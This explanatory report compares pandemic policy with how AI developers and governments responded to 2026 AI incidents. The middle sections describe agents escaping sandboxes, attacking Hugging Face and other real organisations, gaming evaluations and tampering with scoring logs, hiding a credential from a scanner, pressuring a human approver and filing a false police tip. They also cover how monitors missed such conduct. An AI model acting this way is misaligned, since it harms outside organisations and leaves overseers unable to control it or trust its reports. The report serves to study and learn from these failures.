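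This is also not the global ban that Soares had in mind. MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) reports that the US government has called on other countries to adopt similar restrictions, but they are not required to do so.

### The pandemic agreement and the money

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations. They put off the hardest part, an annex on how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. No country can sign the agreement until the annex is finished. Negotiators were supposed to finish it by May 2026 but needed more time, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

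Negotiators still had no text when their ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they claimed significant progress and planned three more rounds, aiming for May 2027.

The dispute is mainly about fairness. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to be able to look up genetic sequences anonymously, while poorer countries fear that they would hand over their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. Krakovna doubted that people would agree in time that advanced AI was a serious problem, but even agreement may not be enough. Governments agree that another pandemic is likely, yet they have spent years arguing about who should pay and who should benefit.

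The United States will not be part of this agreement for now. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement, reports that the United States says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. The country also rejected the 2024 changes to the international health rules.

Funding has been unreliable too. In 2022 governments set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank with about $1.4 billion in early pledges, although the WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international help. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, even though mRNA vaccines had been among the greatest successes of the pandemic response.

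The same government restricted dangerous research, left the WHO and cut vaccine development. These decisions make more sense given what its leaders thought had gone wrong. Bhattacharya had been a prominent critic of lockdowns, and many in the administration believed that the virus came from a laboratory. Other people blamed slow testing or unequal access to vaccines and drew very different lessons. People could easily disagree in the same way about the lessons of a large AI disaster, especially if its cause remained uncertain.

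### Was it "approximately nothing"?

Soares was nearly right about gain-of-function research in 2022. The United States had paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. The pandemic had not yet led to any major new restriction. He would have been too harsh if he had said the same of pandemic policy as a whole, since treaty negotiations had begun and the Pandemic Fund was being set up, though neither had yet made anyone much safer.

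By late 2026 the phrase still fairly describes progress towards a global ban, but it is wrong for the United States, which has a real but incomplete ban on funding the most dangerous experiments. The American policy is fragile because it rests on an executive order. It replaced a 2024 policy, and a later president could replace it too.

The ban came about six and a half years after the pandemic began, which fits the campaigner's estimate of six to ten years. This is evidence against Soares's claim that governments don't respond to such warnings, but it is not very reassuring about AI. Pathogens did not become vastly more capable between 2020 and 2026, so a late restriction on virus research can still prevent most of the intended harm. A restriction on AI that took as long would apply to very different systems from the ones that prompted it.

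*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* takes the whole pandemic as evidence that people usually respond to a crisis in a middling way, neither as well as they could nor as badly as some fear. This seems a reasonable summary, since scientists developed vaccines within a year but governments then spent years arguing about how to share them. One reader replied that with AI, the middling response and the worst one might both end in human extinction. The pandemic can't show whether that is right, because it was unlikely to kill everyone however badly governments handled it.

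## What AI developers did after their own systems misbehaved

American limits on dangerous virus research came more than six years after the pandemic began. AI developers can move much faster, because a company whose model misbehaves owns the model, holds the records of what it did, and can switch it off the same day. But the company loses money and falls behind competitors while the model is off, so the people best placed to learn from a failure have a strong reason to decide quickly that they have fixed it.

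### Sydney and the flattering ChatGPT

Microsoft released a chatbot version of its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. In long conversations the chatbot called itself Sydney, insulted people and threatened some of them. It also told a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, explaining that very long conversations could confuse the model. Four days later it raised the limit to six, and by June it had raised it to 30.

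Microsoft had received at least one warning. In November 2022 a user had complained on its support forum that a test version of the chatbot, also called Sydney, was rude. Few people noticed the complaint until after the launch.

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and praise bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and published a fuller explanation on 2 May. Before the release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so the testers' impressions were its only evidence against the update. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

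OpenAI's diagnosis went further than Microsoft's. It thought one cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people often like being agreed with. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when measurements looked good. But it soon faced commercial pressure in the other direction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, though not the version it had withdrawn earlier.

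### Normalization of deviance among people who use agents

Both chatbots could only produce text. An AI agent can also run code, send messages and change files, so its mistakes have direct effects. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the AI industry's use of agents had become normalization of deviance. Language models are unreliable, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that an agent reads. A careful company would therefore distrust an agent's output and require human approval or a technical safeguard before any important action. Rehberger argued that companies instead give agents more access and fewer checks because nothing went badly wrong last time, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security. He pointed out that the companies selling agents warn about these dangers in their own documentation.

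Vaughan's concept fits some of these companies better than others. NASA had a written rule that its fuel tank must not shed dangerous debris, and then got used to breaking it. Many businesses that use agents never had a rule to break, so their behavior is closer to ordinary carelessness. AI developers do have rules, and an agent that gets out of its sandbox, for example, has breached a standard its developer set. A good test of Rehberger's argument is whether the developer treats the first harmless breach as a serious failure.

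### Warning signs in the first half of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic was training a model called Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They threw away three days of training and changed the tasks.

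Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a larger intervention in April. The company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and it had accidentally trained some models on their private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. It froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating or not working properly. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic did all this before it knew that any of its models had harmed an outsider, which makes it one of the better examples of a developer acting on warning signs alone.

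However, this work concentrated on training and on how Anthropic's own staff used AI. It largely overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners set up. In an evaluation that Anthropic disclosed on 7 April, researchers had asked Mythos Preview to break out of a sandbox and contact one of them. It did so, but also posted details of the escape on several public websites. Others were slow to recognise this as an incident. The AI Incident Database did not create an entry for it until 30 July, almost four months later (*Incident 1613*, 2026).

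OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes warning signs from one of the company's own models, which was built to work alone for very long periods. When a sandbox blocked earlier models, they gave up and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way out. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, although the test's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around its restrictions and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner and explained in its comments that it was doing so.

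OpenAI cut off staff access to the model, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. It restored limited access after replaying some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on the system it was using if the command hadn't timed out. The damage would have been limited, but it was avoided by luck and not by a safeguard, so the low severity rating is generous.

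OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators worked out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The account may be accurate about the model it describes. But OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to the evaluations where the attack began, so the company had not used the lesson where it was next needed.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI missed warning signs in May and June before the attack of 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Axios reports that responders traced the June alert to agents using their message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In July OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted the evaluations without understanding what the agents had been doing.

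Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It had detected and contained an attack by an AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and went public on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore found the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had all the agents' records.

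Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents had done this. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. Some had read online that the scorer checked how an answer had been found. The version OpenAI was using did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

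The agents were mostly stuck on tasks they could not do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found a likely cause in training. During one run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI had a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble but had not used it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

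OpenAI could redact the outside investigators' report, though the investigators noted where a redaction had removed something important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Some readers complained that OpenAI had set restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent investigation.

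### What other companies found when they looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, with the earliest incident in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests.

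In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting website removed it. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's systems and stopped once it concluded they were real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

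Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, when staff were collecting records for METR. It had happened in January, and the company's first search had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million records, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as these four.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. In September, Google confirmed breaches its Gemini models had made in May.

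Government testers found some of the misbehaviour. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 122 test runs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Liu and Gold of CNN write that an Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. The institute said it had not previously seen models use social engineering to pressure a human approver during an unauthorised task. The testers had deliberately given the Anthropic model internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain its behaviour.

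Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July an Anthropic model sent false information about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The incident became public in October. The model was interacting with randomly chosen websites in an automated test. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. Anthropic had told it not to create accounts, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not explicitly told it not to submit forms.

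A spam filter caught the false tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called unacceptable. The company stopped that kind of test and added tools to detect and block such behaviour.

| Event | Earlier sign | Who found it | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | A complaint about a test version | Users | Days |
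| Flattering GPT-4o | Testers' unease | Users and OpenAI | Days |
| OpenAI's long-running model | None in its standard tests | OpenAI staff | At least several weeks |
| Hugging Face attack | Internet access in May and an alert in June | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Five days, and ten before OpenAI came forward |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | Milder recklessness in earlier models | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | At least three months for the earliest |
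| Anthropic's fourth breach | The same | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | More than seven months |
| False police tip | The unrequested posts by Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 12 weeks |

Most of the delay in the Anthropic cases came before anyone at the company knew about the breaches. Anthropic published the first three six days after finding them, but it had held the records for months without reading them closely. Unexamined records are a serious problem for anyone who treats a lack of known failures as evidence of safety. Before 23 July, someone could have assumed, without anyone having checked, that those 141,006 runs were free of serious failures, and correctly used the rule of three to put the failure rate below about 2.1 in 100,000. In fact, six of the runs had involved a break-in, a rate of about 4.3 in 100,000.

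The searches also show how much one company's honesty can help another. Anthropic probably would not have looked when it did if OpenAI had kept quiet. In this respect, the summer of 2026 went better than the months after Davis-Besse, when a warning that could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident never left the company that had it.

### Are rogue agents just an engineering failure?

Journalists often describe these agents as having "gone rogue". Some engineers object that the phrase shifts attention from the people who set up the tests. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was exploring what it could do, with some caution, and "wasn't trying to break things". Cris Thomas of Semgrep blamed the people running the experiment.

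A lot of evidence supports this view. Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection that nobody had checked. At OpenAI, staff dismissed an alert, left the monitors off and gave agents tasks that may have been impossible. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers normally get, its tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold. A company that thinks of its agents as rebels may spend too little time on such dull precautions.

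Anthropic took much the same view at first. In July it called its breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed everything was simulated. It was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew its description of the breaches and said it had relied too much on what the models claimed to believe. The models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had kept going when this might harm someone. The investigation also weakened the grounds for encouragement about the newest model.

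Anthropic's investigators reran Mythos 5 from points in the original incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation led the model to acknowledge more risk of real harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the investigators reran the newer research model, it usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop, which Anthropic had nearly taken as reassuring, may have been luck.

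A second experiment helps explain such behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks on which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. The experiment used an unusually high concentration of flawed tasks, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause. But the result is fairly direct evidence that flawed training tasks can make a model reckless in other settings.

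The engineers are right that people made these mistakes, but the mistakes were of two kinds. Closing an open internet connection fixes the one test it affects, whereas a training process that rewards cheating changes how the model behaves everywhere, including where nobody has thought to build a barrier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Mythos 5 as following its instructions on a false premise that it defended against contrary evidence. An operator would still find that behavior hard to control, although it is less dramatic than a rebellion.

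The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also looked at more than the failed barriers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Pauses and restarts

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company was responding partly to the Hugging Face attack and partly to signs that Astra, its next model, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products.

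OpenAI used the pause to isolate risky work and extend its monitoring. Under a new rule described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, staff had let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to justify continuing, which is an improvement, at least on paper.

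OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and again paused training of its most capable models. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

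The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sandboxes and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

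By September, OpenAI had become better at noticing escapes, though it could not yet reliably prevent them. The agents in May had been online for weeks before anyone responsible understood it, whereas OpenAI made the September escape public within about five days. But the first round of repairs had not prevented that escape, in which a model got out about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run. When OpenAI then looked harder, it found more holes.

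Outsiders still cannot check most of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

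Anthropic paused more selectively, stopping external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training, but some high-risk training tasks remained paused pending manual review or a better monitor.

### Promises to slow down

The companies strengthened some of their public commitments during the year and weakened others. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them. According to Security Careers Help, a cybersecurity website summarising a report in *Time*, Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant.

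Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful company stops while the others continue, it falls behind and the danger remains. But the new condition is weak if every company adopts it, because at most one can be the leader, and several that are nearly level could each decide that they aren't. A leader that paused would also soon lose its lead, and would then have no reason under the condition to stay paused. Anthropic replaced the guarantee with a published list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

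Anthropic still paused some of its training six months after abandoning its pledge. This suggests that a company can pause briefly without a pledge, although it might need one for a long pause. A pause of a few weeks delays a company relatively little, and the incidents gave Anthropic specific faults to fix. The pledge was meant for a harder case, in which nobody knew how to make the next model safe and competitors were not waiting.

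After the summer's incidents, many employees of AI developers asked for a solution to this problem in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic said that many of its staff and some of its senior leaders had signed it. The company distinguished between pacing its own development, which it could do alone, and pacing the whole industry, which would require an agreement that governments and competitors could verify.

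On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on a pace across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the hacks "early warning shots".

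The heads of competing companies rarely agree in public that their products have shown such warning signs. Still, the promise each company could keep on its own was to let in evaluators, who can report that a model is dangerous but cannot make competitors wait. The steps that would slow any company down depended on agreements that did not yet exist.

### What has changed for good

The pauses were designed to be temporary, and OpenAI had ended both of its pauses by October. Anthropic's transfer of engineers was also temporary. Anthropic set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its normal work, and most teams had met them by early summer, before the company knew about its breaches.

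Changes to everyday procedures are more likely to last. Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that each task can be solved, that the sandbox is sealed and that the instructions state what is off limits. OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for another way to succeed. Both companies have therefore recognised that impossible tasks encourage dangerous persistence, a lesson that applies more widely than fixes for the particular holes that agents used.

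These procedures also take continuing resources. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. After a year without incidents, someone will probably propose reducing the monitoring, and the quiet year will seem to justify it. Staff may also get used to false alarms. Anthropic has already found reviewers dismissing genuine flags about faulty training tasks, and a 30-minute rule will not help much if people get used to quickly declaring alerts false.

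It is harder to tell whether newer models are safer. In a simulated version of the malicious package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. This could be real progress, but 30% is still high, and nobody knows how well the simulation predicts what the models would do on the real internet.

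Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the original incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably stopped such behaviour. But those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

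## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their procedures after the incidents of 2026, but either could loosen them again. Governments can make such changes compulsory. By early December, almost five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the US Congress had passed no law in response, although some of its members had written much stronger bills than the ones they had been discussing in June.

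### The rules before the attack

The United States had no general federal law on frontier AI (the most capable models). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The following March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

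California and New York already had their own laws on frontier AI safety, and Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that Illinois legislators had passed SB 315, which requires outside audits. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill that would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. A safety group cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

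That same month, the federal government took two models offline without any new law. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, so that the model would find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department lifted the controls later in June.

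The department responded quickly and forcefully to a warning sign, and it could do so because it already controlled exports. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, and they give officials little say in how a company tests a model on its own computers, which is where the trouble started in July.

The White House was also working on softer measures. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 July the White House was in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary safety standards. On 17 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models.

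The European Union was tightening some AI rules and delaying others, but neither change was a response to the attack. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power under the 2024 AI Act to enforce rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and to fine companies that break them. An amendment that took effect on 27 July, two weeks after the attack, postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028, the National Law Review reported. The postponed duties would not have covered a hacking test inside an AI company, and the rules on general-purpose models mainly concern models that a company has put on the European market.

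### The first bills

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in an emergency. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

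The bill would probably not have covered the attack that drew attention to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test, and one of the models they used was unreleased. There is a reasonable case for excluding tests, since companies might test less if every alarming result led the government to intervene. But the exclusion suggests the sponsors did not design the bill around this attack.

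Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the kill switch bill. The act contained the safety parts of their June draft. A month later, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models because of the attack. He hoped the committee would take up the bill in September.

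Congress was mostly away, however. The Senate was not due back until 14 September, and the House then had one week of work left before the November elections (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). During that week, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who should pay when data centres need upgrades to the power grid (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*). None of the bills from Obernolte and Trahan's package had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and now hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November.

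The politicians who could have hurried AI legislation did not want to. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that Congress couldn't rush it. Trump said the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a hoax.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than Lieu and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Democrat and a Republican in the House, cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. Their bill would have the government's standards agency, NIST, write guidelines to help organisations track and control their AI agents. Such guidelines might help a company that has lost count of its agents, but OpenAI had already received an alert about its agents and let them continue.

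### Investigations, an accord and a deadline

State prosecutors could act without waiting for Congress. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company and its models. The subpoena is one of the few responses that directly concerned the incidents and that OpenAI could not simply decline. According to ITWeb, Bonta also joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in calling on Congress to urgently regulate large AI models.

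An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. This inquiry does not seem to have been a result of the attack, since Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role.

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, who has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's new AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

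A deadline makes a voluntary promise easier to check, because from January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. It doesn't determine how independent the auditor will be. NASA's safety staff had trouble before the loss of Columbia partly because their funding came from the activities they oversaw, and an auditor whom an AI company chooses and pays could have a similar problem.

Governments elsewhere introduced fewer new measures. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel through which it and China could discuss AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could be valuable if an AI agent attacked across a border and each government suspected the other of sending it, but it does not limit what developers in either country may build. The British government's list of AI plans in early September contained no bill on frontier AI,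 and a parliamentary committee called for one a week later. China's new rules of 15 July covered chatbots that imitate human companions, according to the South China Morning Post, and were unrelated to agents that escape from tests.

### The election and stronger bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

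A majority this size is still too small to pass a law that Republicans oppose. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service).

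The bills differ most in who would test a model and what the government could stop.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could block | Stage in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody new | A system in use, after certain serious incidents | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Development, release or internal use that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Trahan is revising it, without Obernolte so far |
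| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model that has no licence | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and growth in capability beyond set limits | Discussion draft |

None of these bills would clearly have prevented the Hugging Face attack. MONITOR would require approval before release, but the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. FRONTIER's emergency power covers development and internal use, but somebody would have to tell the government in time, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until a week after it ended. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, but the final wording would have to settle whether a hacking test counts as internal use.

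The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek damages, which would give developers a reason to isolate their tests properly even if no official was monitoring them.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest bills, partly because it is the only one that deals with the speed of AI progress. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

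None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from June, when Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding them for three years.

The companies' position was less consistent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September, but in October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law.

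On 30 November Amodei called for further measures, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successors, so that researchers have time to test it. He also wants independent auditors to have the same access as employees. Anthropic is delaying the training of its own next model by at least six weeks.

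### Binding rules and voluntary promises

The table lists the main measures of 2026. A measure is "binding" if a company can face legal consequences for ignoring it, or would if it became law.

| Measure | Binding or voluntary | In force or proposed | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | Binding | Passed before the attack | Developers' safety practices in general |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models, June | Binding | Lifted the same month | Misuse by foreign hackers |
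| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Binding | Proposed | Loss of control, except in tests |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Binding | Proposed, under revision | Catastrophic risk |
| EU delay of high-risk duties, 27 July | Loosens binding rules | In force | Costs and readiness of businesses |
| EU powers over general-purpose models, 2 August | Binding | In force | Models on the European market |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, 9 September | Guidelines | Proposed | Organisations' control of their agents |
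| California's subpoena of OpenAI | Binding | Under way | The incidents themselves |
| FTC inquiry | Companies must answer legal demands | Under way | Several AI companies' conduct |
| US–China incident channel, 25 September | Voluntary | Announced | Misunderstandings between governments |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary | Signed | Auditing in general |
| US rule on renting restricted chips abroad, 16 November | Binding | In force | Chinese access to computing power |
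| SAFE AI Act, 19 November | Binding | Proposed | Testing, including before internal use, and the speed of progress |
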